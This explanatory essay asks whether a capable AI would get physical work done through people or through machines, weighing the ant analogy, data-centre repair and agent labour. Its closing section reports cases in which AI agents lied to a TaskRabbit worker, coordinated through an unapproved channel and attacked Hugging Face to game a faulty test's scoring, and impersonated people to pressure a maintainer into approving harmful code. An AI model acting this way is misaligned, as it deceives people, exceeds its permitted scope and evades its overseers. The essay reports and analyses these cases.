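# Would a capable AI use people to get things done, or build machines instead?

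## The question, and the argument from ants

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal in the world will sooner or later need something done that it cannot do itself, such as carrying a parcel or turning a screw. It will then need an intermediary, meaning a person or machine that does the work for it. It might pay, persuade or threaten people, or it might use other AI systems and robots. The choice affects how dangerous a capable AI could become, because people can refuse a request or raise the alarm. According to one argument, based on a comparison with ants, a capable AI would have little use for people and would build machines to replace them.

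The choice is easiest to see in a small job, such as replacing a failed disk in a data centre, where AI systems run. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, reported an annualised failure rate of 1.36% for 2025 across 344,196 drives. Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* puts the number of failures at 4,317, or about twelve a day. Software can detect most such faults without help, but it cannot pull out the dead part. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, has a program called Phoenix that diagnoses faulty machines and returns them to service by itself. When a component needs replacing, Phoenix notifies the data centre staff and skips that server until someone has changed the part. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe much the same arrangement at most data centres, where software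 raises a ticket naming the fault and its location, and a skilled technician fixes it, mostly by hand, usually within days and in urgent cases within hours.

Now suppose an AI agent replaces the ticketing software. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* adds the condition that a reasonable user could rely on the system to act alone on complex goals in certain defined circumstances. This agent's goal is to keep the storage running, and nobody has told it how to get disks changed.

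The AI could pay someone to do the work. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents can post jobs directly. The listings include photographing places, delivering items and surveying sites. An agent with a budget can get anything done that its contractor can do, including driving and walking into a building. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* gives a milder example, in which an insurer's agent can open a claim but needs the customer to photograph the dented car. A secure data centre would probably turn a stranger away, so the agent would do better to go through the operator's own technicians for the disk.

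An AI could also persuade or deceive people. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and simply asking as ways for an AI to get outside help. If the AI needed help with a disk, asking would nearly always be enough. A technician who receives a well-formed ticket goes to the rack, and few would check whether a person wrote it. A ticket that gave a false reason would work about as well.

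The AI could instead send a machine. Robotics and Automation News (2022) reported on a video from the technology company NTT that shows a robot replacing a hard disk in a server. Google has also tested robots that handle drives, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. Progress since then has been slower than one would expect from the videos. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) covers trials at Meta's data centres, where two-armed robots have practised cabling since June 2025. They remain slower than human technicians and work under supervision. In the same article, Helen Oleynikova, head of the company Exclaim Robotics, describes the field as "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

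The robot is one kind of artificial alternative, meaning another AI system, a copy of the same one, or a robot that does work a person could have done. A copy of the agent could diagnose the fault or order the spare part, but only the robot could install it.

As of late 2026, the technician is the obvious choice for the disk. The technician is already in the building and costs a few minutes of wages, while a robot is a large purchase that makes sense only if enough disks fail in one place. Twelve failures a day, spread over several sites, may or may not be enough, and the agent's intelligence has little effect on the comparison.

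### The argument in premises

Ants turn up repeatedly in writing about AI far more intelligent than people, and not always to the same end. Conitzer, in *Ant-Aligned Humans*, supposes that ants had somehow been in a position to align humans with their interests, in order to show how an AI might have options that its makers could not have imagined. The version that concerns intermediaries is about labour, and it runs as follows:

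1. People could train ants for some jobs.
2. Ants are hard to instruct, hard to check and hard to rely on.
3. People therefore invest in tools that they control.
4. A capable AI would stand to people as people stand to ants.
5. So a capable AI would build artificial alternatives and would not use people.

The argument is that a worker can be capable and inexpensive but still not worth using, if giving the instructions and checking whether the job got done take more effort than the job itself. This seems sensible, and managers reason the same way about human workers. The argument doesn't depend on the AI disliking anyone, just as people don't buy vacuum cleaners out of hostility to ants. It also doesn't depend on ants being useless, since the first premise grants that they could do something worth having.

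Data centre engineers already apply something like the third premise to technicians instead of ants. Hong and colleagues note that a technician who moves cables to reach a component can disturb neighbouring links and cause new faults. They want robots partly because software could then schedule each repair exactly and move work off nearby equipment beforehand. But wanting more controllable workers did not remove the need for people. In 2024 the same researchers expected a data centre able to run all its own repairs to be many years away, and their robots call for a person when a cleaning job fails.

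So the "therefore" in the third premise depends on an unstated assumption. The faults of ants lead people to use brooms and vacuum cleaners only because these tools exist at a tolerable price. Without them, people might have put up with a good deal of trouble from ants. The conclusion about AI needs a similar assumption, that an artificial alternative is available or that the AI could build one soon enough and cheaply enough to be a better choice than the person who is already there.

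The fourth premise is vague in a different way. "Stand to" might refer to raw intelligence, or to the ability to give instructions, check the result, or make a substitute. People are far more intelligent than ants and still cannot tell them to clean a floor, which is why Katja Grace (2023) held that communication is missing between people and ants. An AI agent can write to a technician in plain English. However much more intelligent than people it was, it could still lack the communication problem that makes ants so hard to employ.

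An AI that becomes better at designing robots will probably also become better at briefing people, watching their work and persuading them. So the conclusion follows only if machines improve faster as intermediaries than people do under better management, and the comparison with ants doesn't show that they would.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about whether an AI "needs" people tend to mix up whether it could use them, whether it would prefer to, and whether it could do without them.

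The easiest question to answer is whether an AI could use people. Agents can already post jobs that people can take, so software without a body can affect the physical world. But this is little evidence of how large or difficult a project an agent could run this way. Changing a disk takes one person following one instruction, while building a power station takes thousands of people who must trust whoever is directing them.

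Whether an AI would prefer to use people for a job depends on the alternatives, so its choice can vary between jobs and, for the same job, from year to year. An agent might send a robot to restart a frozen server and a technician to trace a damaged cable, without having a general preference for or against using people.

To do without people, an AI would need machines to provide everything its existence depends on. A robot could replace a disk, but the AI would still need a factory to make disks, a power supply, and a way to repair the robot. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed watching for a self-sufficient AI population, one with enough machinery to maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died.

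Whether an AI would prefer machines to people is a separate question from whether it could manage without people. An AI might prefer a robot for every task inside the data centre and still depend on people to mine the quartz for its chips. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Conversely, an AI that could manage without people might still hire them wherever they were cheap. The argument from ants, if it works, shows only what an AI would prefer. Showing that humanity would be dispensable would take evidence about mines, factories and power grids, which facts about ants can't provide.

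### What "capable" covers

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different AI systems. "Capable" here covers a range, with the AI agents of late 2026 near the bottom and systems better than people at everything at the top.

Agents near the bottom can work on a computer for long stretches and can hire help, but the machines they can use are mostly ones people have already installed. At the start of 2026, Cotra thought these agents still lagged behind humans at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and so did worse on open-ended, long-term projects than on one-off tasks. Some of that gap has probably closed since. An agent with those weaknesses would manage a robot factory poorly, and wouldn't manage people very well either.

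Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is further up. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Superintelligence is above AGI. *The AI Industrial Explosion* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

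Definitions of this kind focus on thinking and leave out bodies. *The AI Industrial Explosion* warns against inferring that such a system could not act physically, since people already drive, operate factories and perform surgery remotely, and an AGI with suitable equipment could do the same. That is true, but it depends on the equipment being available. A system could be brilliant at controlling robot hands when the world has very few of them. It could design better ones, but would then have to wait for people or machines to make them.

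The disk example shows that the answer depends on how capable the AI is. An agent of late 2026 calls the technician because it has no real alternative. An AGI might use repair robots in new data centres but still call technicians in old ones, where the racks suit human hands. At the highest level of capability, a machine would do the job better than any technician, so the AI would have reason to call one only if the machine had something more valuable to do. Two people who disagree about whether an AI would hire people may both be right if they have different levels of capability in mind.

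### Instrumental reasons and misaligned goals

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal. Some things, such as energy and money, serve so many goals that systems with quite different aims could all have reason to acquire them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates this with one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are probably at odds if each project might fail for lack of energy. According to the essay, the argument depends on a demanding notion of having a goal, in which the system always acts to bring about as much of the desired outcome as it can, and an AI need not have goals of that sort. Instrumental reasons also depend on how much time the system has. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* takes the case of an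 AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it cannot take over the world in that time, trying to do so would not help it fetch the coffee. Time affects the choice of intermediary in the same way. An agent that has to replace one disk by tonight has no instrumental reason to build a robot, but an agent responsible for a million disks over ten years may well have reason to.

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Most of the reasoning about intermediaries also applies to an AI that does exactly what its owners want, because it still has to choose between the technician and the robot. Misalignment mainly makes people harder to use, since the AI must hide its purpose or find people who don't mind it. A technician will change a disk for an honest or a dishonest system if the request looks ordinary, but may refuse and call security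 if asked to carry the disk out of the building and post it to an unknown address. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes the need to convince a human as a frequent bottleneck for an AI system trying to cause harm in the physical world. General-purpose robots would ease that bottleneck, at least for an AI that had gained control of some. The protection people get from being useful therefore depends partly on how soon an AI can do without them.

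To judge the argument, we first have to ask whether the comparison with ants survives the point about communication. If it doesn't, the second premise has little bearing on people. Next, we need to know which jobs other AI systems can already do and which still take a person. Then we can compare the cost of finding, instructing and checking people with the cost of using robots instead. We should weigh control separately, because the cheaper intermediary may be the less obedient one. Even if machines are both cheaper and easier to control, people might be worth hiring for as long as machines are scarce and have better uses. A good part of the risk that an AI takes power from humanity or destroys it depends on how long the AI would need people at all, which is a question about factories and supply chains as much as about intelligence.

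## Does the comparison with ants hold?

People who doubt that advanced AI would kill everyone may suggest that it would trade with humans instead. A common retort is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace concludes that most people who make this retort are wrong about why humans don't.

The retort assumes that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't just take. Grace thinks this treats trade as only the swapping of objects. A colony owns little besides dirt and crumbs, but it could clear the buildup from a pipe, carry glue to a crack, or check for smoke inside a wall. It could also move out of the kitchen when asked. People couldn't take these services by force, because killing the ants would end the service.

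She then estimates what one such job might cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. Grace raises this to $5 because the ants might want more than subsistence to give up foraging for themselves. To estimate how much the ants could move, she uses a colony of meat ants, which takes weeks to strip a carcass. If the carcass weighs 1.5 kilograms and the job takes three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams. So ants might clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Grace adds that cleaning floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

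The figures in this estimate aren't quite consistent. At 2 milligrams each, 70 grams of food would feed only 35,000 ants, so the colony on the carcass may have been far smaller than a million, and feeding it would cost less than 20 cents a day. The cost is trivial either way. More importantly, the estimate omits the work of managing the ants. Somebody would have to get them onto the floor after closing time, keep them out of the food store, and make sure they had left by morning.

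Grace argues that none of this happens because people and ants can't communicate, though she allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. But very little communication would be enough to start with. If people could tell ants that leaving the house at once would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

An AI can already tell people what it wants. A superintelligence's thoughts might be as far beyond people as human thoughts are beyond ants, but Grace argues that the weaker side of a trade doesn't need to share all of the stronger side's concepts. This seems right, since a bricklayer can build a wall for a physicist without knowing what experiment will go on behind it.

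Grace concedes that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. This concession matters more for the choice between people and machines. She even wonders whether AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it might work out how to talk to ants. Her essay removes one reason for thinking people would be useless to an AI, but other reasons could remain, and readers who replied to her proposed several.

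### Whether a machine could do the work with less

According to one commenter, people could trade with ant colonies only if communicating with them took few resources and the colonies kept their bargains and did some useful class of jobs reliably. Most importantly, people would have to be unable to make anything that did the same work with fewer resources, including a genetically engineered ant that ate less and accepted a smaller share of the gains. The commenter thinks people would fail this last requirement when trading with a superintelligence, because some technology can use fewer resources to do anything a person can do.

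The commenter's illustration comes from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people as a source of power. The machines could have paid people to pedal generators. They could easily have explained the job, and some people would have stuck at it, but pedalling is a poor way to make electricity. The figures in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* support this. The human body is only about 25% efficient at turning food into energy, while some electrical generators reach 60 to 80%. A body also gives off 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs of heat a day, or roughly 2 to 3 kilowatt-hours, which would be worth well under a dollar at ordinary electricity prices even if all of it became electricity.

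Machines easily beat people at generating power, though, because energy is the only product. When a technician changes a disk, the energy in the technician's food hardly matters. The AI needs something that can find the right slot and pull out the right part, and to use a machine for this, it has to count the cost of developing and building one.

The commenter doesn't argue for the general claim that a more economical technology exists for every human job, but there is a fairly good argument for it. Evolution shaped the human body to find food, fight infection and raise children. Anyone who employs a person to turn screws has to support all of those functions too, while a machine designed for screws would have far fewer extra functions to support. It would be surprising if people were the cheapest possible way to do a given physical job. But even if a cheaper machine is possible, engineers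 may not have built it by the time the AI needs the job done.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In a passage that Mayer quotes, he says that an AI that started out connected to the internet would probably find it fastest to get people to do things. They would help create nanofactories, which build things at the scale of molecules, "and then you don't need the humans anymore." He adds that none of this need be public at the time. So even on a view that leaves people no lasting role, the AI uses people first and machines afterwards. How long the first stage lasts depends on how hard the factories are to build. People might stay useful for longer because of comparative advantage, which can make it worthwhile to employ someone who is worse at everything, though it didn't keep horses in work once engines arrived.

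### Owning animals instead of paying them

Another commenter objects to Grace on different grounds, arguing that people can communicate with many animals, some of which even understand exchange, but still don't trade with them in any serious sense. A dog in a film gets a biscuit no matter how much money it earns for its trainer, and people who want a better dog breed one. Beekeepers, on this view, manage their bees with smoke and selective breeding, then take the honey and replace it with cheap syrup.

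This is a strong objection if the question is whether people would benefit from dealing with an AI. As another reader pointed out, being able to talk to their enslavers did not protect enslaved people, so communication doesn't guarantee a fair bargain. Grace says little about what would stop a much stronger party from taking the weaker one's work and giving almost nothing back.

The comparison with ants is much weaker as an argument that an AI would do without people. Farmers get work done through sheepdogs, whatever they give the dogs in return, and an AI that treated people the same way would still be using them.

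The commenter also mentions research chimpanzees, which cost more than $20,000 a year to keep and can't do any work that a customer would pay that much for. They might also attack their keepers at any moment. Chimpanzees are probably more intelligent than dogs, but people put dogs to work because thousands of years of breeding have made them easier to direct. An AI might want to alter people for the same reason, but breeding them would take far too long. Dmitri Belyaev's well-known attempt to domesticate foxes quickly, which began in Siberia in 1959, took around ten generations to produce a substantial minority that were eager for human company. Ten human generations is about 250 years. An AI could probably build robots in that time, and if it were in a hurry, it would get further by offering people money.

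### Language or flexibility

Another reply accepts that ants are hard to employ, but attributes this to inflexible thinking rather than a failure to communicate. Ants are physically able to do the jobs on Grace's list, but they can't organise themselves around a purpose that someone else gives them. Even if a translator could ask a colony to clean a floor, the colony would still have to make a plan, recognise when the floor was clean enough, and find the bin if someone had moved it. According to this reply, the same problem might well arise between people and a superintelligence.

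The first half of the reply is convincing. People can already send ants simple messages. Poisoned bait, for example, falsely signals food. But people can't use such messages to direct a job with several steps, where the right action at each step depends on the result of the previous one.

It's less clear that people would have the same problem. They already run warehouses and repair engines, and they could do the same work for an AI. The difficulty would arise with new kinds of work. An AI might design a device whose assembly took ten thousand exact steps, with no way for a person to tell if one had gone wrong. It might then have to simplify the design so that people could build it, and at some point it would be easier to make a machine to do the assembly. Factories already deal with a milder version of this by dividing the work among people who each learn a small part. So the limits on human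 flexibility would probably rule people out of some jobs well before others, whereas an ant's limits rule it out of nearly all of them.

A related worry is that an AI could think so much faster than people talk that waiting a minute for an answer might seem to it like waiting a year. But a physical job, such as tightening a bolt, takes time whether a person or a machine does it. An AI with many other tasks can also work on them while the technician walks down the corridor.

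### Where people have chosen between animals and devices

People have used some animals, including ants, for jobs that a device might also have done, so we can check these arguments against what happened.

Grace mentions that farmers have used ants against pests since about 400 AD. Citrus growers in southern China bought nests of weaver ants, hung them in their trees, and laid bamboo strips between the branches of neighboring trees so that the ants could cross. Weaver ants attack other insects anyway, so the growers didn't have to tell them what to do. But the ants also bite fruit pickers, and they protect some sap-sucking pests to feed on the sweet liquid these produce.

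In the twentieth century, many growers switched from ants to chemical sprays, which they could apply on the day they were needed and didn't have to keep alive over the winter. But sprays didn't replace ants everywhere. In his review *Ants as tools in sustainable agriculture* (2015), Joachim Offenberg found that weaver ants often controlled pests about as well as chemicals did, at lower cost. People are far more intelligent than ants and have used them for 1,600 years, yet the choice between ants and a spray still depends on the crop, how much the grower minds being bitten, and the price of the spray.

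Ants can also learn some jobs they did not evolve to do. In *Ants detect cancer cells through volatile organic compounds* (2022), Baptiste Piqueret and colleagues gave ants sugar water alongside the smell of cancer cells grown in a laboratory. After three training trials, the ants spent more time near that smell than near the smell of healthy cells. Dogs typically need months of training for comparable work.

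The ants had no trouble learning what the researchers wanted, and training them took about as little effort as training can, but hospitals still use scans, blood tests and biopsies. An ant lingering near a sample indicates at most that the smell is familiar. A doctor needs to know where the tumour is and what type it is, and needs an error rate that holds across thousands of patients. In this case the device is better because it gives much more information and other people can check the result.

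During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a gliding bomb, as he recounted in *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960). A lens in the bomb's nose cast an image of the target onto a screen, and the pigeon pecked at the image. If the pecks landed off centre, the mechanism corrected the bomb's course. Skinner planned to put three birds in each bomb so that two could outvote one that made a mistake. The birds performed well in demonstrations, but the government committee funding the work ended it in 1944 in favour of projects it expected to reach combat sooner. Skinner complained that nobody would take the idea seriously.

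By 1945 the US Navy was using the Bat, a glide bomb that homed in on ships by radar. The Navy revived the pigeon research in 1948 and dropped it again in 1953, when electronic guidance had become reliable. The reasons for dropping the pigeons were different each time. In 1944 the people in charge rejected them partly out of distrust, even though the birds could do the task. By 1953 a device could do the same job without being fed or trained, and could work in the dark.

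Detection dogs have stayed in use longer. In *$19 Billion Later, Pentagon's Best Bomb-Detector Is a Dog* (*Wired*, 2010), the general in charge of the US military's campaign against roadside bombs said that patrols with the best sensors found about half of the bombs, and 80% when they took dogs. This is one officer's summary, not a controlled trial, and the patrols with dogs may have differed in other ways. But he had reason to prefer the sensors, given what they had cost. Airports and armies still use dogs, although each one needs a handler and regular rest.

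British coal mines kept canaries to warn of carbon monoxide until 1986, when the government announced that electronic detectors would replace them. A small instrument can measure the gas directly, but engineers have not yet built a portable one that can pick out faint traces of many different explosives from a street full of other smells as well as a dog can.

Relative to people, canaries and dogs are not very different in intelligence, yet people still use dogs for work and have stopped using canaries. The reason is that engineers found a good enough substitute for canaries but not for dogs. This fits the commenter's point about better technology, and it also shows how long that technology can take to arrive. An AI much better at engineering than people would presumably shorten the wait, perhaps drastically.

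These cases come from the small set of jobs where an animal was a serious candidate, so they do make animals look somewhat more useful than they are in general. Over the last two centuries, machines have taken over most of the heavy work that people once gave to oxen and horses.

### Where people differ from ants

Piqueret's ants needed three rounds of sugar water to learn one smell, whereas people understand instructions. A technician can also ask about anything unclear and send back a photograph of the result, and may report a leaking pipe that nobody mentioned. An AI that hires such a person doesn't have to foresee everything, which makes people attractive for jobs that are hard to write down in advance.

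People also keep agreements, at least often enough for strangers to do business. Unlike an ant, a person can accept a promise and work today for money that arrives next week, and contracts and reputations make this safer for both sides. But the person has to believe that the AI will pay, so an AI that cheated people would find them harder to hire. It would have a selfish reason to be honest for as long as it expected to need them.

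The most important difference between people and ants is that people already run the world's industry. People did not need help from ants to make the first broom. An AI that wanted to replace people with robots would begin with robots from factories where people work, running on electricity that people supply. It would therefore need people's help to replace them.

Finally, people can resist in ways that ants can't. They can work out who is poisoning them and persuade others to cut off the poisoner's electricity. An AI therefore couldn't ignore people as a householder ignores the ants in the garden, even if it had no work for them. The risk that hired people might turn against it would be a reason to build machines instead. But replacing people might alarm them, and for a while they would still control most of what the AI needed.

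In one respect people are worse placed than ants, because they have no physical advantage over machines as secure as the ant's small size. An ant can walk through a crack in a wall, and engineers have struggled to make a machine that small that can also feed itself and find its way home. People's main physical advantages over today's robots are dexterity and the ability to cope with unfamiliar places, and robot makers are working hard to improve both in their machines.

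## What other AI systems can do, and what still takes a person

Most jobs an AI might need done are computer work, physical work, acts that need a legal identity or a licence, or acts that need another person's trust. Other AI systems can already do much of the computer work, but they are much less help with the rest, and better robots would help only with the physical work.

### Four kinds of work

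Suppose an AI agent manages a company's data storage and has to open a second server room. It can compare suppliers, plan the layout and configure the machines on a computer, but a person or a robot has to carry the servers in and bolt them to the racks. In many places, only a licensed electrician may connect the power, and only a person or a registered company can rent the room. The customers also have to trust the new site enough to let their data move there. So even if other agents could do nearly all of the project, the agent might still be unable to finish it without a person.

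AI agents can do more physical work as engineers connect more equipment to software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) mentions a standard that Anthropic previewed in August 2026 for letting agents find and operate many different programmable devices. An agent connected to a microscope could focus it and read the image without a person's help, though someone would still have to put the sample under the lens. Zhu and Cai conclude that robots and automated laboratories have worked within set limits, but that the evidence doesn't yet show they are reliable in open-ended settings without supervision.

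Licences and signatures are a different sort of obstacle, because a machine can't overcome them through skill alone. Zhu and Cai distinguish a model's competence from its authority to act, which can be broad or absent however well the model reasons. A robot that wired the server room perfectly still couldn't certify the wiring as a licensed electrician unless the law changed.

An AI might need very few people for this, however. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, two programs can form a binding contract without a person reviewing it. Each program must act for a person or company, who is bound by the contract but need not do anything at the time. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, but one person could hold that position while an AI made every decision. One signature could cover the lease on a very large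 building. An AI prepared to break the law could also use a stolen or invented identity, though this would fail if somebody checked it.

The need for trust is a less rigid limit on what AI systems can do. A lender trusts a borrower, a caretaker lets a contractor into the building, and a programmer accepts a stranger's improvement to shared software. No law reserves any of this for humans, and plenty of people already take advice from chatbots. But people often want to deal with somebody they have met, or somebody they can blame if things go wrong. An AI that can't offer this has to find a person who will vouch for it, or else deceive someone. People's trust in AI systems could change quickly, and a few well-publicised deceptions would probably reduce it.

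### Why agents are the easy choice for computer work

When an AI agent needs help with computer work, the obvious choice is usually another agent. A new agent starts in seconds, while even on a marketplace where agents hire people, the agent has to wait for someone to accept the job. If one agent is useful, the operator can run fifty copies if they can pay for the computing. The new agent also takes its instructions as text and files, which the first agent already has.

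The largest well-documented example from 2026 is the rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with himself as the only engineer. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed or added anything else. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices, or about 31 cents per original line.

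Sumner first spent about three hours talking with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about how to express the old code's patterns in the new language. Claude turned this conversation into a written guide. Sumner then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two more looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. He ran about 50 of these automated workflows over the 11 days, with around 64 agents working at once at the peak.

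About two minutes into the full run, several agents were using commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands, and the work resumed. Later, when agents kept writing long comments to excuse poor workarounds, he added one rule for the reviewers, and the agents stopped within hours. Getting 64 human contractors to change how they worked would have taken more coordination, and some of them would have missed the new instructions.

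Copies can even give a kind of second opinion. Sumner found that an agent that had written code tended to favor accepting it, much as a human programmer does. So he gave the reviewing agents only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible.

Several things made this job easier than most. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and Bun had a test suite that made more than a million checks on the result. Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output and having Claude change the process when something went wrong. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. The new version had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all since fixed. The case is strong evidence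 that agents can replace a team of programmers when someone has already built a good way to check the work, but much weaker evidence about jobs where no such check exists.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. They had also begun to ask each other for less help. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Attendance declined at help sessions held by several teams, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by humans. Staff could take the same sort of question to colleagues or agents, and they increasingly chose agents.

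But the agents often needed help themselves. In the six months before OpenAI published the figures, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The figure also doesn't distinguish briefly clarifying a task from correcting an agent that has gone wrong. This matters because an AI directing the agent toward its own goal could explain what it wanted, but it would still have to notice, as a human researcher does, when the agent was wasting time on a hopeless approach.

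### Where agents lacked judgement

Agents have done worse in research, where nobody can write the tests beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and six days to produce a paper. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

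The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the team's survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People supplied credentials, fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft.

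The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though neither paper had met the agents' own standard.

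Each agent had a reviewing agent that read its drafts over many rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. An outside AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. They mostly responded to the harsher reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have reconsidered their approach. The reviewing agents, like Sumner's, could find the faults, but this did little good when fixing them meant starting again.

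This limits how useful copies are as intermediaries. A copy can put in more hours or take a fresh look at a draft, but it will probably share the original's poor sense of when to abandon a plan. An AI with that weakness might gain more from one experienced person than from another hundred copies of itself. But it would first have to recognise the weakness, and the agents in this experiment gave little sign of doing so.

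Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw nearly all the same failings. They plan to try newer models, which may well do better. For now, an AI has little reason to hire a person to write a clearly specified program, and more reason to hire someone who can tell whether a line of research is worth continuing.

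### When agents went beyond their instructions

In all of these cases, people had set up the agents to work with other agents. We would learn more from seeing what an agent turns to when nobody has told it whom to use. The closest cases are those in which agents did things their operators had not approved, and these are hard to interpret.

The best-known case is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources and act on its own. In one test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

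The model came up with the lie it told the worker, but the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who later went through the testers' account, found that a person had suggested TaskRabbit to the model and operated the website for it. People often tell the story as if the AI had thought of hiring a human itself. The test showed that a model could talk a worker into helping, but it showed very little about whether the model would have looked for one. Later models can also read images, so an agent today often wouldn't need a person for that puzzle.

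AI agents showed far more initiative in the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, and intended each agent to work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and grew out of the team behind the TaskRabbit test, later sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

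Most of the agents that began this had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. They soon began to use one another as intermediaries. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

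Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents "barely even thought about humans." Their circumstances may explain this better than a preference for machines. Other agents were already running, many of them with the same problem, and all the work was done on computers. Any person the agents approached would have had little reason to help them cheat on a test and some reason to report them.

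Training may also partly explain the agents' lack of interest in people. Cotra noted that, according to OpenAI, the company had trained its agents to collaborate with one another through an approved tool, and that agents had also communicated through an unapproved channel during earlier training. She thought it very plausible that the lack of interest came from the circumstances. The agents believed that a program would check their work, so they studied the program. She expected that if they had read that humans would check it, they would have put similar effort into getting around the humans. The same models spend much of their time talking to people and understand them fairly well.

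In a second incident that month, agents also turned to people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing seven of them on a security exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of the actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The code needed a human maintainer's approval, so the agent posed as several people and pressed the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

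The agent tried to use a human because it needed that approval to reach its goal. Extra agents could not have given it, because it depended on a particular person's trust. In the same exercise, another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. So the agents in these tests sought help from both people and other agents, depending on who had what they needed.

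AISI accepts that its test setup partly made this possible. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as it usually did in such tests. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going outside the permitted scope. AISI can't tell how far the agent understood that the people were real. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they weren't 19 independent choices.

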